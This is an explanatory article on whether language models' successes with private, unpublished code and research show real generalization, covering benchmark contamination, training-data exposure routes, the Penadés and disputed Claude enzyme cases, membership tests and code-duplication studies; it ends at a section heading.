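# Private, Unpublished Work as Evidence of How Well AI Models Generalize

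## What does a success on unpublished work seem to show?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of existing text. People disagree about how far its abilities extend beyond that text. One common kind of evidence comes from people who give a model their own private, unpublished code, documents, data or proofs. When the model handles this work well, they conclude that it can do more than repeat its training data.

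In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described in March his experience with coding agents, which are programs that let a model read and edit a software project's files. Some of his projects use libraries "too private or too new to feature in the training data", and in his experience the agent still "works just fine". He had expected agents to push programmers towards old, well-known tools, because a couple of years earlier models seemed much better at popular languages such as Python and JavaScript than at rarer ones.

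Willison's explanation is that the agent reads enough of the existing code to pick up its patterns, then tests its own output and tries again until it has filled the gaps. With his own brand-new tools, he starts by telling the agent to read their help text.

Willison's post is a short account of his experience that doesn't count projects or failures, and earlier research points the other way. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) cites studies in which code generation performance fell by 37–57% on unseen or private code. Both could be right, because models can still succeed often after a large drop, and Willison was writing about the latest models in good agent software.

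### Training, cutoff, context and harness

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In post-training, developers use more examples and practice tasks to turn this text predictor into an assistant.

The training data is everything used in either stage, and it extends well beyond the public web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. Besides web pages, the sources include private datasets from third parties, text that earlier models generated, and examples of real office work that OpenAI commissioned from professionals. OpenAI may also use people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its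 coding agent Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Work that was never published may therefore still be in the training data.

A training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. It matters for the "too new" half of Willison's claim, but the stated cutoff can be earlier than the actual end of the data. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, yet OpenAI's crawler was still gathering pages for the model in May, and the company collected some of the other data as late as August. A library released in early May is newer than the stated cutoff but could still be in the training data. Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists the end of the training data separately from a "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive.

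In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model starts every prompt from the same blank slate. Unless a private project somehow got into the training data, all the model's information about it must come from the prompt. This material, including files, instructions and documentation, is the context. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens of context at once, which Anthropic equates to about 555,000 words.

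A harness is the software around the model. It gives the model a list of available tools, such as a command that runs a program. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and runs the model again. A coding agent is a model and a harness working in this loop, so Willison's "works just fine" applies to both together.

### Why public tests wear out

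People usually measure a model's ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures generalization (success on cases that were not in the training data) only while its tasks stay out of that data. Once test items or their equivalents get into the training data, the benchmark is contaminated.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such decline in detail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each gives the model a real problem report and asks for a fix that passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix from a snippet of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code change word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details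 of a fix from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI compares the effect to showing students the exam questions and answers beforehand.

Exposure to related information can also help a model. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a statement that a particular version of the software had introduced such a parameter. A model can learn that sort of fact from public release notes without any exposure to the benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmark validity, makes the general point that memorised partial answers or closely related information can spoil a result just as leaked test items can.

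Contamination also affects tests outside programming. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large web collections for the text of well-known tests and found that one collection contained 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon become contaminated too, because people copy them into repositories, forums and other datasets. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, concludes that researchers can rarely rule out contamination, and that this weakens any inference from a score to a capability.

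Private work seems to solve the problem of models having seen the answers in training, because nobody has posted the answers or discussed them on a forum. Benchmark makers often hold back a private set of tasks for this reason, OpenAI now asks for more privately authored tests, and mathematicians applied the idea to research problems in a 2026 project called First Proof. The owner of an unpublished codebase seems to have such a test already.

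Privacy only addresses contamination, though. OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for instance because the tests rejected correct solutions or let incomplete ones pass, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A private test can have the same faults, and fewer people are able to notice them.

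### From "never published" to "generalizes"

People argue from a private success in several steps, and each step needs its own support. Willison does not make the whole argument. He says that the agents work and suggests how, but many readers will draw the remaining conclusions themselves.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The owner never published the artifact, so it was not in the training data. | Was the artifact really unknown to the model? |
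| It was not in the training data, so the success was not recall. | How much of the artifact exists elsewhere in similar form? |
| The success was not recall, so the model generalizes out of distribution. | How much did the user's material and guidance supply? Do models do worse on private code than on public code? What have controlled tests found? |
| It worked here, so it would work on other private projects. | Which private results get reported? How much should one result change an estimate? |

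People seldom state the last step, though the conclusion probably depends on it most. A claim about what "the model" can do covers many cases, but the evidence is usually one case that somebody found worth telling.

Suppose a firm asks an agent to add late-payment reminders to its in-house invoicing program, and the new code passes the firm's tests. What might explain the agent's success?

The model may be recalling the artifact itself. Perhaps a contractor once left a copy of the program, including the reminders, in a public repository without the owner's knowledge. The owner would then be mistaken in believing that the code is private.

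Another possible explanation is transfer from similar public items. Many public invoicing programs send reminders, and the model may adapt a familiar solution to new names and a new layout. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "soft contamination" for overlap in which the public version matches the private task in content and differs only in wording or form.

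The firm may also have supplied much of the answer. Suppose the program already sent order confirmations. The agent could have found that code, copied its structure and changed the message and the trigger. If the request also named the right file and described the desired behaviour, the agent had even less to work out. Willison gives a similar explanation.

The remaining possibility is wider generalization. Suppose the firm has an odd rule about partial payments in two currencies, unlike anything in the training data, and nothing in the project shows how to apply it to reminders. The agent notices the conflict and works out a sound solution. People usually mean this kind of success when they cite private work as evidence against mere repetition.

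Most real successes probably involve more than one of these explanations. Even the modest ones count as generalization in the ordinary sense, whether the model adapted a public pattern to a project that was not in its training data or learned an unfamiliar library from its help text. The difference may not matter to a firm that only wants its reminders sent, but it does matter when somebody treats that success as evidence of how the model would do on a harder or more unusual job.

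### Unseen is not the same as out-of-distribution

An item is "unseen" if the training data does not contain it, and "out-of-distribution" if it differs in kind from what the training data does contain. The argument above conflates the two. An owner can often say something useful about whether an item is unseen, but does not know the training data well enough to judge whether it is out-of-distribution.

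Unpublished work can still be ordinary. For example, a firm's programmer might have written a web page in Python last week for employees to claim travel expenses. Nobody outside the firm has a copy, but the page is about as ordinary as software gets, with a form, a few checks and a database table. Another firm might run its machines with its own language, in which instructions sit on a two-dimensional grid and the program moves across it in the direction of the last arrow it reached. A new script in that language is unusual as well as unseen, so a model's success on the expenses page is little evidence of how it would do on the script.

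Public languages of this odd kind exist, and Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five of them as a test. Befunge-98 runs on a grid much like the one just described, while Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory cells. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and the top models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the odd languages no model got above 11.2%, even with the full language documentation in the prompt and, in some conditions, up to five attempts with error messages in between. (The languages are public, so some of these very programs may be in the training data. An item can be unusual without being unseen, too.)

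Models scored higher on the same problems in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which tested them in four of the languages. They had a full harness that let them keep files, run code as often as they liked and submit each answer up to three times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this on Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27.

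Within months, agents had shown that 11% was not the limit of what these models could do. But their success does not settle how far the models generalize, because they handled a strange task by finding a way to do most of the work in one of the most familiar languages. That skill is useful, though it may fail on a strange task that can't be handled this way.

Even researchers find it hard to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar input. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the line blurs as training data grows towards the size of the internet, especially when companies do not disclose what they used. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how models respond to unfamiliar input, the researchers controlled the training data by training a model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors. They then tested it on stories with typing errors. The owner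 of a private codebase cannot control a commercial model's training data in this way.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasters extend trends in test scores. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track progress in autonomous software engineering, and it counts forecasting that progress as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for handling severe risks. If scores rise because models have had more exposure to the test, the forecast is based on the wrong trend. Successes on private work also affect forecasts. Someone who thinks they show wide generalization will expect fast progress even in fields with little public data, while someone who attributes them to similar public code will expect those fields to lag.

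A buyer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Anthropic advised customers to start with Claude Opus 5 for most work, and to consider Claude Fable 5.1, at twice the price per token, if the cheaper model fell short in their own tests. How much such a test reveals depends on the private work the customer includes. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues compared were within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages on the odd languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. A firm that tests agents on its expenses page could easily conclude that they are all about equally good, and later find that they differ on the machine scripts.

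Anthropic applies this distinction in its risk thresholds. Its system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from help with novel ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the threshold for novel weapons if it could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the one for novel weapons, partly because of "weak novel ideation". Anthropic still applied the extra restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5.

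## Was the artifact really unknown to the model?

An owner who calls a program private usually means that nobody at the firm ever put it online. The owner can vouch for that, but whether a model was trained on the program also depends on what everyone else who has held a copy did with it, and on what data the model's developer has collected and bought.

A model can encounter a private artifact (work its owner has never published) in two ways. The artifact may be in the training data, where it can affect the weights, or the model's tools may fetch a copy from the web during the task, even if the weights hold nothing about it. Either one undermines the claim that the model had never seen the work. The owner can prevent the fetching by cutting off web access, but can't undo training that has already happened.

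### Code that was public for a while

In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli cybersecurity company, came across a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private repositories from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and exposing their contents. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository in question had once been public. By then GitHub returned an error for its pages, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had them in its index.

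Lasso then found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had returned content from one of its own repositories, co-founder Ophir Dror told TechCrunch (*Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed*, 2025). The repository had been public by mistake for a short time, and Bing had cached it. Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at any point in 2024 but no longer were. Copilot could still reach data from more than 20,000 of them, which belonged to more than 16,000 organisations.

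Copilot was getting the pages from a search cache while it answered, and Lasso did not show that it had been trained on them. *Private GitHub Data Lingers in Copilot Training* (2025), a blog post that quotes these figures, gets this wrong in its title, and the original LinkedIn post seems to have made the same mistake. A model that recites private code may have looked it up while answering rather than seen it in training.

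The finding still matters for training, though less directly. If Bing's crawler could copy a repository while it was briefly public, a crawler gathering training data could too, and making the repository private afterwards would not remove the model developer's copy. Lasso didn't test whether this had happened to any of the 20,000 repositories.

There is better evidence that models retain things people posted by accident. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, examined five widely used commercial models and confirmed an average of 92.6 cases in which the generated code contained real personal information, such as contact details or credentials. They confirmed each case by finding the same information in a public GitHub repository, but without access to the training data they could not trace any one string to its source.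 They expect they missed some cases, because people edit and delete repositories after a model has trained on them.

An owner who remembers a repository being public "only for a weekend" can't assume it stayed out of the model's training data. It may well have, but nobody outside the model's developer can confirm that.

### Copies that other people hold

Most commercial work is handled by many people. A contractor keeps the project folder, a client receives the source code with the finished program, and a former employee saves a few good examples for job interviews. The owner may have no record of these copies.

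Some private work is sold, and the sources for GPT-6 Astra included private datasets from third parties. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload actual files from their past and current jobs, after removing confidential and personal information. The contractor decides what counts as confidential, and the firm that originally paid for the work may never learn that it was uploaded.

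Companies also close or change owners, and press reports in 2026 described AI developers buying the code of defunct companies. The programmer who wrote that code could truthfully say that it was never published. People who vouch for private work usually mean only that, which doesn't rule out a sale.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. For a randomly chosen in-house program the chance is probably small, since developers have bought only some of the large amount of private code that exists. But the chance is higher for the kind of work developers look for, such as well-documented professional projects, and owners are likely to choose that same kind of work to test a model.

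Research is harder to keep private than code, because the valuable part is often an idea that can be stated in one sentence. A team may keep its manuscript private but reveal the idea in a conference talk, a poster, a grant summary or an earlier paper. A model could learn the idea from any of these without being trained on the manuscript.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents built on the company's Gemini model propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, was one of its early testers. His team had spent years on a puzzle about certain stretches of DNA that move between bacteria, and had an answer it had not yet published.

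These stretches of DNA travel by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only some bacteria. The mobile DNA makes its own heads but no tails. The same elements turned up in several species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage can usually infect only a narrow range. The team's unpublished answer was that the heads join tails from various phages, which lets the DNA enter various species.

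Penadés gave the co-scientist the question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the team's own answer. He told the BBC he was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

The team had already published a good part of the answer, although the version of the story many people heard sounds like the ideal private test, with an unpublished answer, a surprised owner and a denial of access. The team's 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* states in its title that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system this paper along with the question. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately, and that the system had put them together.

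The co-scientist still had a real step to make. In 2023 the team thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and they later learned that the heads can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist proposed the wider possibility without having seen that result. New Scientist suggested that the system may simply have overlooked the limitation that had held the researchers back.

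Anyone who knows that the elements steal tails, and that tails determine which bacteria a particle can enter, is close to the answer when asked how the elements get into new species, because the question points to the missing connection. A specialist might still fail to make it, as the team did for a time, and choosing that hypothesis over plausible rivals was useful work. But the result can be explained without supposing that information leaked from Penadés's computer or that the system worked the biology out from scratch. Rerunning the system without the 2023 paper would show how much the paper contributed, although the model might also have learned of it in training.

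### Conversations with the model

An owner can also expose work by sharing it with a model. Whether the conversation may enter the training data depends mostly on the type of account.

Anthropic's rules for training on user data differ between consumer and commercial products. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans allow training on their data. The setting covers both chats and Claude Code sessions from those accounts, and Anthropic keeps participants' data for five years. The change did not apply to business, government and education products, or to programs that call the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

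Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the company may train on a consumer conversation if the user has turned on the setting that allows it or has opted in another way, such as by joining a testing programme. The company may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to improve the detection of misuse. It does not train on incognito chats, whatever the setting.

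When a user allows training, Anthropic may use the whole conversation. It excludes raw content from connectors, which link the model to services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the chat. If a researcher connects a Drive folder and asks Claude to summarise an unpublished draft, this rule excludes the draft from the training data, but the summary seems to be eligible because it is part of the conversation.

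OpenAI and Google had broadly similar terms in 2025. Both could train on consumer chats unless the user changed a setting, and both excluded business accounts by default. GitHub likewise excluded customers on the Business and Enterprise plans of its coding assistant. Companies often revise these terms, so the relevant version is the one in force when somebody shared the work. Some business customers can also get zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing them, as in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

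Even if a firm has a strict business contract, one employee may paste a difficult function into a personal account. If that account allows training on conversations, the function could end up in training data without the rest of the team knowing. An outsider can learn from the terms only what the AI company permits itself to do, not which eligible conversations it used or for which model.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen drafts

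A dispute that began in September 2026 was about this gap. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a huge collection of genetic sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20, which they wrote up for human readers.

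Recul describes one system, from viruses that infect bacteria, that combined three features: an enzyme biologists already knew, a partner gene next to the enzyme's gene, and a long stretch of DNA nearby that repeated at regular intervals, in units of about 200 letters. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". Its scientists found that the repeats are active during infection, but as of October nobody knew what the system does.

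Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a story from The New York Times, reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on the same story, adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes, which the team nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had published none of this, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts.

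The possible exposure was extensive. Recul, citing an interview Mestre gave to CNN, reports that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. In an October interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, Mestre said that extensions had also given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including the team's Google Drive and Slack messages. He said the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

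Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If that is accurate, neither the model nor the scientists could have learned of the repeats from Mestre's conversations.

The second part of the reply goes further than Anthropic's published terms, which allow training on consumer conversations if the user agrees. The two are compatible, because Anthropic need not use all the data it is permitted to use. Whether the terms allowed training on Mestre's chats depended on his plan and settings. Anthropic introduced the training choice in August 2025, and by about then his team already knew of the repeats. The terms alone can't show whether Anthropic trained on his chats, so outsiders have to rely on its word. As of October, nobody had produced evidence contradicting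 the company's account.

Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work. He told CNN that he could not demonstrate that it had, and that he found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" implies. He pointed out to Anadolu Ajansı that the agents had received a fairly narrow problem about one family of enzymes and a dataset that experts had already processed. Even if Claude had reached the result without help from his work, he would call it AI-assisted science.

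Anthropic's own accounts differ slightly on how much its scientists contributed. In its announcement, the company said they provided only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to Bot Mutiny's description of the technical report, the agents ran the search without human intervention, and the scientists then directed a further analysis for which Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts can be reconciled if "discovery" means only noticing the repeats.

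Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' session records show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the odd repeats. They also link this recognition to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general. A model with a general ability to spot repeats could notice these without having read about them.

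That makes recall less necessary as an explanation, but earlier exposure could still have contributed. The agents reduced 3,500 candidates to 20 by judging which were interesting. A model trained on enthusiastic discussion of jumbo phages and their enzymes might judge differently from one that wasn't, and its written reasoning might not reveal that influence.

The close match between the two findings is weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases. Two groups that search the same public sequences for unusual members of the same enzyme family may well find the same thing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", which suggests the knowledge had also spread informally.

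Based on the public evidence, the model seems more likely to have found the pattern independently than to have learned it from leaked work. Anthropic's denial is specific, the sequences were available to anyone, and there is a plausible account of how the model spotted the pattern. But the case is poor evidence of what a model can do with wholly unknown material. Although the pattern had no published description, as far as Anthropic knows, the DNA was public, the enzyme was known, and the search had a well-chosen target. Mestre decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

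### What an outsider can check

Mestre, or a firm with a private codebase, could try to check whether the model was trained on the work by running a membership test. This is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The easiest version is a completion test, in which the tester gives the model the first half of a document and sees whether it produces the second half word for word. The New York Times used outputs of this kind in its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

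The test is reasonable because a long passage could continue in an enormous number of ways, so a model that produces the exact continuation has probably seen it before. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) reports experiments that Liu did with six colleagues on how far this reasoning can be trusted.

Researchers usually define whether a text is "in" the training data by the sequences of n tokens, called n-grams, that it shares with that data. OpenAI checked GPT-4's test questions for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues chose a very inclusive rule, under which a text is a member if it shares even one n-gram of the chosen length with any training document. A text that is a non-member under this rule ought to be new to the model.

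In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model and collected passages that it could complete word for word. They removed those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the removed passages. When the researchers also removed everything that shared a run of five tokens with any of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

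The model could complete the remaining passages either because the data contained near-duplicates that differed just enough for the filter to miss, or because the passages were predictable. For example, given "Part I, Part II, Part III", a model will continue with "Part IV" even if it has never seen that table of contents.

The second experiment took the opposite approach. The researchers started with a text the model had never seen, such as a news report on a sprinter's Olympic race, and scrambled it by breaking it into pieces, replacing many of its tokens with random ones, or switching letters between upper and lower case, until no version shared an n-gram with the original. After a few steps of further training on these versions, the model could complete the original word for word. It had trained on the text in any ordinary sense, though not by the technical definition.

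A developer could search its training data for an owner's text, find no match, and truthfully report that the text was not there, even though the model had learned its contents from an altered copy. This could happen without anyone intending it, through translation, reformatting or a colleague's paraphrase. The next section discusses how common such altered copies are.

Liu and colleagues still regard a word-for-word completion as strong evidence that a text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. The strength of that evidence depends on how predictable the passage is. Much ordinary code is predictable, so correctly completing a standard login function is no evidence that a model was trained on a particular firm's code. Reproducing an odd internal code name, an arbitrary constant or a programmer's private joke in a comment would be much stronger evidence.

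A failed completion is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers had to search for passages that their first model could recite, because a model reproduces only some of what it trains on. A model may have learned how a firm's program works without being able to recite any of it, and that knowledge could still help it with a task.

Statistical tests for whether a text was in a model's training data measure how predictable the text is to the model, on the theory that familiar text is more predictable. But Liu and colleagues cite work showing that several of the collections used to evaluate these tests were flawed, because the texts in the training data differed systematically from those outside it. If the texts in the training data are mostly older, for example, a test can score well by detecting a text's age. They also cite other researchers who argue that the line between texts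 inside and outside the training data is inherently blurred for natural language, because people often repeat one another's phrases.

Even with full access to the training data, someone would still have to search it for the artifact. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another copyright case, the authors who were suing asked to inspect the training data. Liu uses the case to ask how someone would search ten trillion tokens for one article. A plain text search misses paraphrases and translations, and comparing meanings across that much text takes too much computation.

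For most owners, ordinary records will be more useful than any test on the model.

| Route | What the owner can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| A repository that was once public | Its visibility history, search caches and web archives | Whether a training crawler copied it |
| Contractors, clients and former staff | Contracts and lists of people with access | Whether anybody uploaded or sold a copy |
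| Talks, drafts and earlier papers | Everything the team has presented or circulated | How far the idea travelled afterwards |
| Conversations with a model | Each person's account type, settings and chat history | Which eligible conversations the provider used |
| Sale or closure of a company | The terms of the sale or liquidation | Later resale of the files |
| Web search during the task | The log of the agent's tool calls | Very little, if the log is complete |

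Only the last of these is fully under the owner's control. For the others, a clean record makes exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out. The reduction is large for a program that three people wrote on a company network and never showed to anyone else, and much smaller for a research idea that a dozen people have discussed for four years.

The date of the work can help more than any of these records, because a program that a firm wrote after a model's training data ended cannot have affected that model's weights. The owner has to use the date the data actually ended, not the stated cutoff, and account for any older code that the programmers reused.

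## How much of a private artifact exists elsewhere in similar form?

Even if a program is too new to be in a model's training data, the model may have learned from many others that do the same job, because firms have similar needs and programmers tend to meet them in similar ways.

### A scale of similarity

Suppose the firm's program includes a function that extracts the number, due date and total from the text of a supplier's invoice and checks that the lines add up to the total. It also handles an unusual practice of one supplier, which charges a deposit on each pallet and refunds it two invoices later, unless the customer has a complaint open at the time. Publicly available functions could resemble this one closely or only distantly.

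| Level | What the public item shares with the private one | A relative of the invoice function |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every character | A contractor's upload of the same file |
| Near-duplicate | Almost all the text, apart from small changes of wording, naming or layout | The same file with `total` renamed `amount_due` and a few comments missing |
| Semantic duplicate | The content, in different words or another form | A stranger's function that extracts and checks the same fields in a different style |
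| Same template or task type | The general outline | A function that reads bank statements and checks them against the closing balance |
| No close relative | General programming knowledge only | Nothing public deals with a delayed pallet refund |

The less similar the closest match is to the private artifact, the more the model has to work out for itself. A model that has memorised an exact copy only has to reproduce it. With a semantic duplicate, it already has the method but must adapt it to the firm's names and data. The bank-statement function gives it little more than a plan.

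Some parts of a function may have more close matches elsewhere than others. For example, a company's refund function might read a date, which is one of the most common tasks in programming, and then apply a refund rule that may be unique to that company. It therefore makes more sense to grade each part separately than to grade the function as a whole.

### How repetitive code is

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010), Gabel and Su asked how much of a new project a programmer could finish using only copy and paste, with access to all the code anyone has ever written.

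One study estimated how much of a project's code also appears in other projects, using 420 million lines from about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. It treated each program as a sequence of tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and searched the other projects for every run of tokens of a given length. A token counted as redundant if it was in at least one run that also occurred in another project. A project's redundancy was the share of its tokens that were redundant.

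Gabel and Su did this once with the code as written and once after replacing the names programmers chose with placeholders, so that `path[len]` would match `word[i]`. They ignored copied files because they wanted to know how often programmers write the same thing by coincidence. The ranges below cover the median projects in the three languages.

| Length of the run | Redundant as written | Redundant with names replaced |
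|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens (about three lines) | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens (about five lines) | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens (about eleven lines) | 0–2% | 2–5% |
| 120 tokens (about seventeen lines) | 0–1% | 1–3% |

The 98% is less striking than it seems because, with the names removed, a line that calls a function and stores the result looks much the same in any program. The rows for three to five lines are more informative, since they show that programmers often write the same short passages independently.

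Once a piece of code reaches seventeen lines, its exact text is almost always new. An owner who says that nobody has published this exact code is therefore probably right, but the same is true of nearly any program of moderate length, however ordinary.

Gabel and Su did not test commercial code, but they doubted that it would differ much. Of the 30 projects they examined more closely, two were less repetitive than most in some respects, perhaps because their fields are specialised. One was a linear algebra library and the other a program for stitching panoramic photographs. Private code from a specialised field may also be less repetitive.

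Deliberate copying adds a great deal to this coincidental similarity. *DéjàVu*, a 2017 study of GitHub by Cristina Lopes, Máj and six other researchers (reprinted in Máj's 2023 *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*), covered 428 million Java, C++, Python and JavaScript files from 4.5 million projects. It excluded forks, which are GitHub's labelled copies of other projects.

The researchers looked first for identical files, then for files with the same tokens but different spacing or comments. For looser matches, they used *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015), a tool designed to find near-copies in very large collections. It counts how often each token occurs in a file and ignores the order. They set it to report files that were at least 80% similar.

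About 85 million of the 428 million files were distinct. (The study's abstract says 70% were copies, but its counts give about 80%.) Distinct files made up 60% of the Java files, 29% of the Python, 27% of the C++ and 6% of the JavaScript. Excluding files with a near-copy as well reduced the share to 30% for Java and 3% for JavaScript.

Much of this duplication came from people copying whole libraries into their projects. In JavaScript, 70% of files were in the folders where a popular package manager puts downloaded libraries. Near-copies often came from programs that generate code.

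A firm's own invoice function has less than an 80% chance of having a public counterpart, because popular libraries account for so many of the copies. But the firm's project folder probably contains some of the same libraries, so when somebody reports that an agent handled a private codebase of 200,000 lines, many of those lines may be public.

### What duplicates do to a score

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how much near-duplicate files distort test results. Researchers commonly split a collection of code at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. If the collection contains near-duplicates, some end up in both parts. Allamanis checked ten widely used collections whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies, and found that duplicates still made up 5% to 69% of the files.

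Allamanis then trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript. It was right 55.1% of the time on a test set that included near-duplicates of training files, and 49.1% of the time when they were removed. Its accuracy on names that programmers choose dropped from 17.7% to 8.6%. The accuracy of a separate tool for predicting variable names dropped from 55.0% to 34.4%. Names are probably affected most because a model can predict a bracket from the rules of the language, but can hardly predict an unusual name that wasn't in its training data.

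The gap widened when Allamanis enlarged the network, which gave it more room to memorise duplicates. These were small models built for single tasks, and their percentages are out of date. Today's models are much larger but also train on far more data, so the old trend can't be extended to them.

The arithmetic still applies. Allamanis writes a score on duplicated data as a weighted average, and a private test works the same way. If a share *s* of the tasks have close public relatives, and the model succeeds at rate *p* on those and *q* on the others, then

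score = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

Suppose a firm gives a model 100 jobs, 80 of which closely resemble work that exists elsewhere. The model succeeds on 76 of those 80 and on 6 of the other 20, so it scores 82%. At the same two success rates, it would score 43% at a firm with 20 familiar jobs and 80 unfamiliar ones. Neither firm could tell from its total score alone that the model fails at 70% of unfamiliar jobs.

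### Semantic duplicates in a model's training data

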